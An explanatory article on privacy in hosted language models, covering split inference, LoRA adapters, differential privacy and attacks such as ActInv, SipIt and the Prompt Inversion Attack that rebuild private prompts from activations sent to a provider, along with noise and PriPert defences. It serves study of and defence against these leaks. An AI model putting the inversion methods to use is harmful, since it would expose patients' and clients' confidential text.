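# Privacy leakage from shared model weights and activations, and how local differential privacy limits it

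## What customers send to a model provider, and what local differential privacy promises

In model-as-a-service, one company, the provider, hosts a large language model on its own machines, and other organisations, the customers, query the model or adapt it to their own work over a network. Few organisations have the chips, data and engineers to train and run large models themselves, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues point out in *From Models to Services* (2026), a systematic review of 120 studies on the security of such services.

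Customers usually send a model provider plain text, which the provider can read. A hospital with patient notes or a law firm with client files may be unwilling or legally unable to do this. A customer can instead run the first few layers of the model itself and send only the resulting numbers, called activations. It can also train a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, and upload that, or train alongside other customers and upload an update after each round. None of these methods sends readable text, but activations, adapters and updates all derive from private text, and a receiver who knows how the customer computed them can sometimes reconstruct that text.

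Under local differential privacy, the customer adds random noise to data before sending it. This puts a provable limit on how much anyone can infer from what is sent, whatever attack they use and whether or not the provider is trustworthy. The noise also reduces accuracy, because the provider's part of the system has to work with noisy data. Much of the research in this area is about how much accuracy is lost for a given privacy limit.

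### From a sentence to activations

Suppose the customer's text is "Anna has type 2 diabetes." A tokenizer is a fixed program that cuts text into pieces, called tokens, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. It might split this sentence into six tokens: "Anna", "has", "type", "2", "diabetes" and the full stop. The model uses each token's number in the vocabulary to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The six embeddings together form a grid with six rows and 4,096 columns.

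So far the transformation hides nothing. The table is part of the model, so a provider that received this grid could match each row against its own copy of the table and read off the tokens.

The grid then passes through the model's layers. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has about 32. Each layer begins with an attention step, which usually updates each token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The vector at "diabetes" therefore comes to include information about "Anna", but not the reverse. The layer then transforms each vector separately and passes six new vectors, again of 4,096 numbers each, to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The term "activations" refers to all the vectors between input and output.

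In split inference, the customer and the provider agree to split the model after a certain layer, say layer 4. The customer runs the tokenizer, the embedding table and layers 1 to 4 on its own hardware and sends the six resulting vectors to the provider. The provider runs layers 5 to 32 and returns the result. Split fine-tuning divides the model in the same way for training. The customer sends activations for every training example, usually several times, and the provider may send back gradients, which are numbers used to adjust the customer's layers to reduce the error.

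With an early cut, the customer needs little hardware, but the activations are still close to the embeddings. A late cut mixes the text more thoroughly, but the customer needs more hardware and holds more of the model's weights, which the provider may not want. Attackers have rebuilt prompts from activations of this kind, so a few layers of processing don't necessarily make a sentence unrecoverable. The activations have plenty of room to hold the original text. The example sentence takes up 25 bytes as text, while its six vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up 49,152 bytes, or about 2,000 times as much.

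### Adapters and training updates

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on the customer's own examples. If it changes every weight, the result is as large as the original model, and a provider with a thousand customers would have to store a thousand full copies. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, which has become the standard one. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. The method leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns a correction to it, with the restriction that the correction must be the product of two thin matrices:

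W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small, such as 4 or 8. For an input vector x, the layer computes W₀x + BAx. Training adjusts only B and A, so the number of trainable parameters falls from d × k to r × (d + k). For a square matrix, it falls from d² to 2rd, as stated in *BaRA* (2026), a recent method for choosing the rank.

GPT-3, the biggest model that Hu and colleagues tested, has vectors of 12,288 numbers. One square attention matrix of that size has 150,994,944 entries, while its correction at rank 4 has 2 × 4 × 12,288 = 98,304, fewer by a factor of 1,536. Hu and colleagues corrected only two of the matrices in each layer and left everything else frozen, which cut the file they had to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. By their arithmetic, 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes when stored this way,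 compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. Quality fell slightly or not at all. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, the small model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with an adapter of 0.3 million parameters and 86.4 with all 125 million retrained. By 2023 people had already made hundreds of thousands of these adapters, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), which describes a system for serving thousands of them from one machine.

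Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the base model. Everything in BA at the end comes from training on the customer's data. A customer that uploads a finished adapter therefore gives the provider the results of that training, already separated from what the base model learned earlier. The adapter's 35 megabytes is small next to the base model's 350 gigabytes, but it is enough space for several million words of plain text. This doesn't prove that an adapter retains its training text, but it means that small size alone can't rule that out.

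In federated fine-tuning, several customers train one adapter together. A server, which the provider may run, sends everyone the current adapter. Each customer trains it for a few steps on private data and uploads the change in B and A, but never the text itself. The server averages the changes, applies them, and sends out the new version, repeating the cycle for tens or hundreds of rounds. A single update may reflect only one small batch, whereas a finished adapter combines the overlapping effects of thousands of examples. The customer computes the update by multiplying error signals by the activations of the text in that batch, so the update can retain traces of particular sentences.

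### What the provider can see

Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted model service into five technical layers, from the supply of models and adapters to the use of the output. They also identify five trust boundaries, where data passes between parties that have no particular reason to trust one another. Activations, adapters and updates all cross TB4, the boundary between customer and provider. There the customer hands over data and gets back an answer, along with claims about which model ran and how many tokens it used. Zhou and colleagues observe that most research centred on the model itself assumes the provider is trustworthy, and so does not examine this boundary.

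For customers who would rather not trust the provider, the paper defines a class of adversary, A_P, made up of the provider and any intermediary such as a reseller. A_P can see all prompts and outputs and how the service runs, but not what stays on the customer's machines. The paper has no separate category for split inference, though it resembles what the paper calls a decentralised or edge deployment, in which different parties run different layers of one model.

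Under split inference, the provider has the activations and its own layers. It normally also knows the weights of the customer's layers, because it supplied them, which makes it feasible to work backwards from the activations to the tokens. It doesn't have the tokens themselves or, if the customer adds noise, the random numbers used to generate that noise. A provider that hosts a finished adapter has B, A and W₀, and can run the model on any input, with or without the adapter, as often as it likes. It doesn't have the training examples. In federated fine-tuning, the server has every customer's update from every round, as well as the shared adapter before and after each round. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, can hide individual updates from the server, but customers then depend on the protocol and on whoever runs it.

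Most work on these leaks assumes an honest-but-curious provider, which follows the agreed protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A_P is a wider class that also includes providers that swap in a cheaper model or overstate the bill. For split inference, the narrower assumption already covers most of the danger, because the provider can study the numbers a customer sends without breaking any rule.

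Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and concluded that, against the provider, a customer can change only what it sends. Of the 50, 20 address the provider or an intermediary, and customers can adopt only six of those on their own. One of the six tests whether the provider is running the model it advertises, which doesn't protect confidentiality. The other five alter the prompt or hold part of it back. The strongest protections are ten cryptographic and hardware schemes, all of which need the provider to take part. Some are also very slow. A cryptographic system called PUMA took around five minutes to produce each token from a model with 7 billion parameters. Processors with built-in confidential computing are much faster, with an overhead below 7% for most queries, but a customer can't switch that protection on, or check that it is on, unless the provider allows it.

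Customers can use the arrangements above only if the provider supports them. Split inference requires the provider to release the early layers and accept activations partway through the model, and a customer can upload an adapter only to a service that takes them. Once the provider offers this support, the customer controls the noise and can add it without asking permission or relying on anyone's good behaviour.

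### Differential privacy, central and local

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, not of a particular output. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues set up the original version in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. A trusted server holds a database of sensitive records. When someone asks a question, the server computes the true answer, adds random noise and releases only the sum. Call the whole procedure M, and call two databases D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

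Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the two databases produce identical distributions of outputs, so the answer carries no information about which one was used. As ε grows, the distributions may differ more and an observer can learn more. The δ term allows for a small probability that the cap of e^ε fails. It has to be very small, because with δ around one over the number of records, a procedure could publish a few people's records in full and still satisfy the definition.

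This is the central form, and the server in it sees everything. The local form does away with the server. Each data holder runs a randomised procedure R on its own input before sending anything, and the condition now has to hold for any two inputs x and x′ that it might have had:

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S]

Local differential privacy has much the same formula as central differential privacy, but it is far stricter. The central form requires that one record among many make little difference to the output. In the local form there is only one input, and replacing it with any other must make little difference to the output.

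Survey researchers were using a procedure of this kind in the 1960s, long before anyone had written down the definition. A privacy researcher who blogs as Ted works through it in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*. An interviewer wants to know how many people took illegal drugs last week. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads they tell the truth. On tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user therefore answers "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and a non-user with probability 0.25. Either answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

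No single answer is incriminating, but the survey can still estimate how many people took drugs. If 400 out of 1,000 people say "yes", we can subtract the "yes" answers that were random. About 500 people answered randomly, and about 250 of them said "yes". The other 150 "yes" answers came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the group took drugs.

Local differential privacy removes the need to trust the server, but it makes the estimate much noisier. With 10,000 respondents, the estimated number of users has a standard error of about 100 people. A trusted server that knew the true count could satisfy the central definition at the same ε by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3. This gap grows with the square root of the number of respondents.

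### What a value of epsilon means

Epsilon is hard to judge by eye, and it helps to turn it into a statement about an observer. Suppose the provider has narrowed a customer's input down to two candidates, x and x′, and considers them equally likely. It then receives the noised output. By Bayes' rule the new odds are the old odds, one to one, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities with which the two candidates produce that output. Local differential privacy caps the ratio at e^ε. So the provider's confidence in the right candidate can reach at most

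e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For randomised response this gives 75%, which is exactly the probability an interviewer should assign to someone being a user after they answer "yes", if they were equally likely to be a user or not beforehand. The ceiling is 73% at ε = 1, 95% at ε = 3, and 99.97% at ε = 8.

How sure an observer can become also depends on how sure they were beforehand. In Ted's example, an observer who starts out 10% sure can end up 94% sure when ε = 5. The maximum is lower when there are many candidates, because the observer has more to rule out. For n equally likely candidates, it is e^ε / (e^ε + n − 1). All the figures below use this formula, with 50,000 standing in for the size of a model's vocabulary.

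| ε | Two equally likely inputs | A prior suspicion of 10% | One token among 50,000 equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 0.005% |
| 3 | 95% | 69% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 5.6% |
| 12 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 76% |

The two-candidate column is the safer guide to what a value of ε guarantees, because the last column assumes equally likely words, and words in real text are not equally likely. An attacker can use a language model, which would put most of its probability on a single word after "Anna has type 2". The last column does help to explain why a scheme with a large ε can hold up in some experiments. All the figures are upper limits on an attack's success. A particular attack on a particular scheme often does much worse, but then the customer is relying on the attack being weak rather than on the theorem.

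The guarantee also depends on what counts as one input, which might be a single token, a whole document, one record in a training set, or all of a customer's data. The same ε means quite different things in these cases. A customer that adds noise while training its own adapter typically protects each training record, meaning that the adapter would have come out much the same without that record. The provider could still learn from the adapter what the records have in common, such as that the customer treats diabetics.

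This makes claims about differential privacy easy to inflate. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use the method, but NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. To help people assess such promises, the agency published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

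### Clipping, noise and the rules for combining releases

Flipping coins works for a yes-or-no answer, but activations and updates are long vectors of numbers. The usual method for these is to limit the size of the vector and then add noise in proportion to that limit.

Clipping limits how far apart two vectors can be. The customer picks a maximum length C and replaces each vector v with v · min(1, C/‖v‖), where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This shrinks any vector longer than C to length C without changing its direction. Otherwise, an unusual input could produce a vector so large that it stood out through any fixed amount of noise. Two clipped vectors can be at most 2C apart. This maximum distance is the sensitivity, Δ, and the noise has to be large enough to mask it.

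The two standard kinds of noise are Laplace and Gaussian. The Laplace mechanism adds to each coordinate a random number whose density falls off as exp(−|z|/b), with b = Δ/ε. Δ measures the difference between two vectors as the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates. This gives a pure guarantee, meaning δ = 0. The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and measures Δ as straight-line distance, which is usually much smaller for long vectors, but it requires δ > 0. For ε below 1, a standard deviation of Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is enough for the guarantee.

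Suppose a customer clips a vector of 4,096 activations to length 1, so that Δ = 2, and chooses ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/100,000. The formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 19.4 in each coordinate. Over all 4,096 coordinates, the noise has a length of around 1,240, while the signal has a length of at most 1. The provider's layers probably couldn't do anything useful with the result. If instead a trusted party adds up the vectors of 10,000 people and applies the same noise once, to the total, much less of the signal is lost. When the vectors point in broadly similar directions, their sum has a length in the thousands and is still fairly clear despite the noise.

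Training with central differential privacy relies on this averaging. The usual algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, clips the gradient from each training example, sums the gradients over a batch and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. As Zhou and colleagues note, whoever trains the model has to apply the algorithm, and with a hosted model that is usually the provider. The resulting model is safer to show to outsiders, but the provider has seen the data. A customer can instead run the algorithm locally and upload only the result. This works for adapters and updates, but not for a single prompt, because there is nothing to average over.

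Privacy budgets add up under composition. If one release is ε₁-private and a second release about the same data is ε₂-private, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. This is because the noise in the two releases is independent, so the probability of seeing both is a product, and the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. A customer that uploads 100 updates at ε = 0.1 each has therefore used a total budget of 10, which puts the two-candidate ceiling above 99.99%. More careful accounting gives smaller totals for many small releases, at the cost of a little δ, but the total still grows with each release. The same rule applies within a sentence. If each of six tokens gets its own noise at ε = 1, the total budget for telling apart two sentences that differ in every word is 6.

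Under the post-processing rule, no computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. This holds even if a provider trains a decoder on a million examples or uses a model that nobody has built yet. The rule also covers honest uses, so the customer or the provider can round the noised numbers, try to clean them up, or train on them without using up any privacy budget.

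### Metric privacy

Local differential privacy is hard to apply to text because it requires that the output for any input could plausibly have come from any other input. Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues explain in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (2019) that a procedure that replaces words privately must give each word a non-negligible chance of becoming any other word in the dictionary, however unrelated. Because unrelated words vastly outnumber related ones, the replacement almost always loses the meaning.

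Randomised response works poorly when extended to a vocabulary of 50,000 words. It reports the true word with some probability and otherwise picks one of the other words at random. At ε = 1, it reports the true word about once in 18,400 attempts. Reporting the true word half the time requires ε = 10.8.

Metric privacy relaxes the demand. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues developed the general theory in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, with location as one of their examples. Someone may not mind revealing that they are in Paris and not in New York, but may well mind revealing that they are at the Moulin Rouge and not at the office. So the protection should be strong between nearby places and can be weak between distant ones. Given a distance d between inputs, the condition becomes

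Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y]

for all inputs x and x′ and every output y. Researchers who work on text often write d_χ-privacy (d-chi-privacy) for the same thing. Ordinary local differential privacy is the special case in which any two different inputs are at distance 1. The central form fits as well, if the distance between two databases is the number of people in whom they differ.

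For words, Feyisetan and colleagues measured distance between embeddings, which tend to lie close together when words have similar meanings. Their procedure adds a random vector z, with density proportional to exp(−ε‖z‖), to a word's embedding and outputs the dictionary word nearest the result. The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If two words are a distance d apart, starting from one instead of the other changes the distance to any point by at most d, so it changes the probability density there by at most a factor of e^(ε · d). Choosing the nearest word is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee. For a string of words the distances add up, so the guarantee is weak for two long passages that differ throughout.

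The gain in usefulness can be considerable. Feyisetan and colleagues report a loss of less than 2% when training binary classifiers on the altered text. This is an easy test, though, because a classifier needs only the gist of a review to tell whether it is positive or negative.

This changes the meaning of epsilon. The two-candidate ceiling becomes e^(εd) / (1 + e^(εd)), so at ε = 1 an observer can be at most 73% sure which of two words was sent if the words are at distance 1, and 99.97% sure if they are at distance 8. These distances depend on the embedding, and one embedding may use a scale ten times larger than another. The noise also grows with the number of dimensions. In n dimensions, the random vector has an average length of n/ε, so with 300 dimensions and ε = 10, which would be a very weak setting under the ordinary definition, the average length is still 30. Whether that is a lot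 depends on how far apart the words are. Feyisetan and colleagues say that their ε is in general not comparable with the standard one, and they do not claim the classical guarantee.

The information that metric privacy hides also depends on which words are close to the original. In "Anna has type 2 diabetes", the neighbours of "Anna" are mostly other first names, so moderate noise may well conceal which one the customer wrote. The neighbours of "diabetes" are mostly other illnesses, so a provider that receives "asthma" in its place can't be sure of the diagnosis but can be fairly sure that the sentence is about somebody's illness.

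## Rebuilding a prompt from the activations sent to the server

Noise reduces accuracy, so a customer has a reason to add it only if activations without noise reveal the text. People who build split inference systems have often assumed that they don't. Cunningham (2026) still defends a version of this view in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. Cunningham's system keeps the embedding table, the first two layers and the last two layers of Mistral 7B on the customer's own graphics card, and runs the 28 layers in between on a rented cloud machine. It produces eight or nine tokens a second over an ordinary internet connection. Cunningham calls the activations that cross the network "abstract geometric objects" and argues that recovering the text from them is infeasible without the embedding table.

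This argument holds only if the cloud machine's owner does not have the customer's layers. Mistral 7B is public, so anyone can download its layers. Cunningham therefore requires the customer to fine-tune its own layers and keep the result secret. Ordinary split inference does not meet this condition, because the provider supplied the customer's layers.

Cunningham also tested an attack by training a small network on about 880 examples to predict each token from its activations. It predicted 59% of tokens correctly when the customer held the first two layers, and 35% when the customer held the first eight. The test covered only 221 tokens, and the results varied by about ten points between runs. The network also processed each position separately, so Cunningham treats these figures as a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. Cunningham still considers the system an improvement for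 organisations that would otherwise send plain text.

### How ActInv works

In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) tested the same belief with a stronger attack called ActInv. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious provider that knows every weight in the model, including the customer's layers and the embedding table.

The provider can't simply run the customer's layers backwards, but it can run them forwards on a guess and compare the result with the activations it received. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ possible six-token prompts, far too many to try, so ActInv guesses embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of ordinary numbers, so the attacker can change it by tiny amounts and use the gradient to find which changes bring the resulting activations closer to the ones received.

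Write F for the customer's layers, h for the activations the provider received and e_v for the embedding of token v. The attack has two stages:

1. Find a grid of embeddings ẑ, one row per token, that minimises the distance between F(ẑ) and h.
2. For each row ẑ_j, output the token v whose embedding e_v is closest to it.

To rebuild the prompt "Anna has type 2 diabetes.", the provider would start with six embeddings picked at random from the table. It would run them through the customer's layers, compare the output with the six vectors it received, and adjust all six embeddings at once. Fan and Wang repeat this 2,000 times, measuring distance by the angle between vectors. If the attack works, the fifth embedding ends up closer to the one for "diabetes" than to any other in the table.

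### What it recovers

Fan and Wang ran ActInv on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters and four Falcon3 models with 1 to 10 billion. The customer held the first five layers. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general questions averaging 36 tokens, and iCliniq, a set of 7,321 conversations between patients and doctors, with prompts averaging 112 tokens.

On every Qwen3 model and both sets of prompts, precision (the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct) was above 99.7%, and recall (the share of original tokens that the reconstruction contained) was above 98.4%. Falcon3-1B leaked least, with a precision of 96% to 97% and a recall of 92%. The largest Falcon3 model was above 99% on both measures. ActInv returns exactly one token per position, so counting position by position would make precision and recall equal. They differ, so Fan and Wang must be counting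 in some other way. ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, is a better check on word order. It ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 out of 1.

The time per prompt is less certain. Fan and Wang report about 40 seconds for 100 tokens on one consumer graphics card, but also an average of 7.2 minutes per prompt on Qwen3-8B. The longer time fits better with their measured speed of 0.2 seconds per token for every 100 steps. At that speed, 100 tokens and 2,000 steps would take nearly seven minutes. Either time would be practical for a provider, since it can store activations and attack the interesting ones later.

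### Why the text is still there

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, first posted in October 2025, that different prompts almost never produce identical activations, even though many of the operations inside a model discard information when taken one at a time. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.

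The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Every operation in a standard transformer is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the difference between two prompts' last-token activation vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. The difference isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, such as weights that make an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last-token activations. This holds for all pairs of prompts up to a given length at once, because there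 are only finitely many. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that a finite number of gradient descent steps can't move the weights into the zero-volume set, so training preserves the property.

Two different prompts can still produce the same activations if they differ only in tokens with identical embeddings. Rounding the weights to save memory also breaks the smoothness assumption, although Nikolaou and colleagues found no such collisions when they rounded weights to four or eight bits. They also found none among the roughly five billion pairs of prompts in their main search. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations of the closest two prompts were 0.62 apart, and the threshold for treating two vectors as the same was 0.000001.

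An attacker can recover a prompt one token at a time because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker tries every token in the vocabulary until one produces the first vector received, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second. For six tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most 300,000 trials. Injectivity alone wouldn't make recovery this easy, since a good cryptographic hash function also gives different inputs different outputs, for practical purposes, and nobody can invert it.

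Nikolaou and colleagues used this idea to build SipIt, an algorithm that uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. With Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt found each token after trying around 0.2% of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that activations are the prompt "in disguise" and that data protection rules should treat them as the user's own words.

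Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower method on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts without a mistake. Common function words caused most of the failures, while content words were recovered almost perfectly. The attacker can also work out which part of a reconstruction to trust without seeing the original prompt, because the mismatch between computed and received activations jumps by many orders of magnitude after the first wrong token.

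The injectivity theorem, which Fan and Wang cite as the foundation of ActInv, doesn't quite cover what ActInv does, because it applies to prompts made of real tokens. ActInv searches among all possible vectors, most of which aren't the embedding of any token, and two of those vectors could well produce the same activations. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), models are invertible only if the inputs are restricted to real text, and an arbitrary input that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original. ActInv's success through five layers is therefore an experimental finding, and it may not carry over to much deeper cuts.

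### Sixty layers deep

Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*. They studied systems such as Petals, in which volunteers each host consecutive layers of a large model and pass activations along a chain. In their main test, four participants shared Llama-65B, and the attacker, last in the chain, received activations that had already passed through 60 layers. A plain search followed by a nearest-token lookup, essentially the same method as ActInv, recovered only 38% of tokens. Many sets of embeddings gave nearly the right activations, and most of them corresponded to meaningless text.

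The Prompt Inversion Attack makes two changes. During the search, it penalises each guessed embedding for its distance from the nearest real token, which keeps the guesses close to possible text. It then picks tokens from left to right. At each position it takes the ten tokens nearest to the guess, adds ten likely next tokens from a smaller language model, runs every candidate through the layers and keeps the one whose activations best match those sent to the server. The penalty alone raised accuracy to 55%, the new token selection alone raised it to 65%, and both together raised it to 88.4%. The best earlier attack reached 22.8%.

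A token counts as correct in these figures only if it is in the right position. The prompts were airline reviews, and the attack recovered 66% of the names and other key terms in full. That is about the rate one would expect for a three-token name if each token had an 88.4% chance of being right.

Fan and Wang compared the attacks on Qwen3-8B with five layers on the customer's side, scoring each by the average of its precision and recall. ActInv scored 99.5% in 7.2 minutes per prompt, and the Prompt Inversion Attack scored 98.5% in 9.6 minutes. SipIt was so slow that they compared it with ActInv on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, about four tokens. Both scored 99.7%, ActInv in 0.8 minutes and SipIt in 4.9. So the simplest attack is good enough when the customer's side has few layers, and the added complexity of the others matters mainly when it has many.

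Qu and colleagues also tested something close to Cunningham's condition, that the customer keeps its own version of the early layers secret. The attacker knew the public base model but not the LoRA adapters on the layers before its own. It first assumed that those adapters did nothing, then reconstructed the prompt and adjusted its estimate of the adapters to fit the activations better, running these two steps five times. It recovered 85.4% of tokens from Guanaco-65B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-65B, and about 90% from two smaller fine-tuned models. An adapter changes a model only modestly, so the public weights are a good starting point. Keeping an ordinary adapter secret therefore isn't enough, though these tests left the embedding table public, and a customer that heavily retrained its own table might be better protected.

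### Keeping more layers on the customer's side

Cunningham's figures suggest that splitting the model at a later layer would make the prompt harder to rebuild. On Cunningham's hardware, each extra local layer adds only about 3 milliseconds per token, compared with roughly 100 for the trip across the network.

Fan and Wang measured how the number of layers on the customer's side affects ActInv's precision on Qwen3-0.6B. ActInv was too successful on unmodified activations for differences to show clearly, so they first set the smallest half of the activation values to zero. Precision on the general questions was then 99.8% with two layers, 92.9% with five and 77.7% with seven. On the medical prompts, it was still 86.8% with seven layers. Much of this fall depends on the zeroing as well as the depth, since precision at five layers was still 99.8% without the zeroing.

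Stronger attacks lose less accuracy on deeper layers. Qu and colleagues found that accuracy on Llama-65B fell from 93% after 16 layers to 87% after 64 of its 80 layers. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a 4,112-token medical prompt from activations in the middle of Llama-3-8B, with a token-matching score of 87 out of 100. Nikolaou and colleagues found that SipIt takes only slightly longer on later layers, and that the activations of different prompts usually move further apart with depth, which should make them easier to distinguish. Much of the drop from 59% to 35% that Cunningham measured is therefore probably due to the weakness of the attack.

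A customer that also wants to hide the model's answer has to protect the activations the cloud machine sends back, as well as those it receives. In Cunningham's layout, the returned activations are only two layers short of the output, and the cloud machine can study them too. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes PIDI, an attack that uses the activations at both ends of a split model to rebuild the prompt and the response together.

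### Adding plain noise

The other common remedy is to add random Gaussian noise to the activations before sending them. Fan and Wang tried five levels of noise, each ten times the one before, and had another model, GPT-4o, grade the resulting answers from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria. The table gives ActInv's precision and the average grade for the general questions, with five layers on the customer's side.

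| Noise level | Qwen3-0.6B, tokens recovered | Qwen3-0.6B, answer grade | Falcon3-1B, tokens recovered | Falcon3-1B, answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| 0.001 | 99.7% | 3.14 | 95.8% | 2.45 |
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 | 95.8% | 2.15 |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, noise has almost no effect until the highest level, where it stops the attack but also ruins the answers. At that level, the model answered a test prompt about why some people enjoy being scared by horror films and roller coasters with remarks about whether an investment would be profitable. Falcon3-1B is worse for the customer, because its answers become useless while the provider can still read nearly four-fifths of the prompt. Larger models show the same pattern. On Qwen3-30B, prompt recovery was 97% at the fourth noise level and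 9% at the fifth.

A useful setting for Qwen3-0.6B may lie between the last two levels, a range Fan and Wang didn't test, but the reason for the sudden fall suggests that any useful range is narrow. If the activations for two candidate tokens are a distance g apart, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, only noise along the line joining them can make an attacker confuse the two. The standard deviation along that line is σ, however many coordinates there are. When σ is a sixth of g, an attacker choosing between the two picks the wrong one about 0.1% of the time. When σ is half of g, this rises to 16%, and it would be higher with a real vocabulary, which has many more candidates. Noise in other directions does little to confuse the attacker, but it still distorts the input to the provider's layers.

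Nikolaou and colleagues prove a related result, that SipIt recovers the exact prompt as long as the noise vector at each position is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The Prompt Inversion Attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens on Llama-65B with noise of σ = 1, which sharply reduced the quality of the generated text. Rounding the activations to eight bits barely hindered the attack. Rounding to four bits did hinder it, but also badly damaged the text.

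None of these noise levels corresponds to a value of ε, because the experimenters didn't clip the activations first and so had no bound on sensitivity from which to calculate a guarantee. Without clipping, the levels are also hard to compare between models, because the same amount of noise has less effect on larger activations.

### PriPert

If most random noise is wasted, a customer might do better to choose how to alter the activations. Fan and Wang designed a defence called PriPert that does this. Some small changes to the activations would lead an attacker to very different embeddings, and the customer can estimate which ones from the gradients of its own layers, without knowing anything about the provider's layers.

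Fan and Wang developed two versions. One adds a vector in the most misleading direction. The other scores every number in the activations by its effect on the reconstruction, keeps the highest-scoring share and sets the rest to zero. This second version did better in early tests, and they used it from then on. They still call the result noise, although the method removes selected values and adds nothing.

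The improvement is large on Qwen3-0.6B. When PriPert zeroed 70% of the values, ActInv's precision on the general questions was 18% and the answers had an average grade of 2.63. Gaussian noise at the fourth level gave almost the same grade, 2.64, but ActInv's precision was 94.5%. With half the values zeroed, PriPert reduced precision to 37%, compared with 93% when the customer zeroed the smallest half. On Qwen3-8B, PriPert also reduced the Prompt Inversion Attack's success rate from 96% to 46%.

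Zeroing half the values worked less well on other models and prompts. On Falcon3-1B, it left a precision of 59% and cut the answer grade to 1.19, compared with 1.98 under fourth-level noise. On Qwen3-30B, ActInv still recovered 48% of the general questions and 54% of the medical ones. Fan and Wang think medical prompts are harder to protect because specialised terms have few close neighbours in the embedding table, so an attacker's guess can be further off and still identify the right word. A reconstruction with half its tokens missing may therefore still contain the diagnosis.

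PriPert takes about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on the customer's hardware, compared with about one second for plain noise. Protecting only the tokens that another model marks as private reduces this to 1.2 seconds.

PriPert doesn't satisfy local or metric differential privacy. Both require random noise with a known distribution, whereas PriPert uses the prompt itself to calculate what to delete. Fan and Wang instead prove a theorem that gives a minimum distance between the attacker's reconstructed embedding and the true one. The theorem states that looking up the closest token will fail if this minimum is more than half the distance to the nearest other token.

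The second step doesn't follow. Suppose the true token is at 0 on a line and its only neighbour is at 1. A reconstruction at −0.6 is more than half the gap away from the true token, but the true token is still the closest. The proof uses the triangle inequality to put an upper limit on the distance to the neighbour, but the inequality gives only a lower limit. Even a correct proof would cover only attacks that look up the nearest token, while SipIt and the Prompt Inversion Attack check candidates against the activations.

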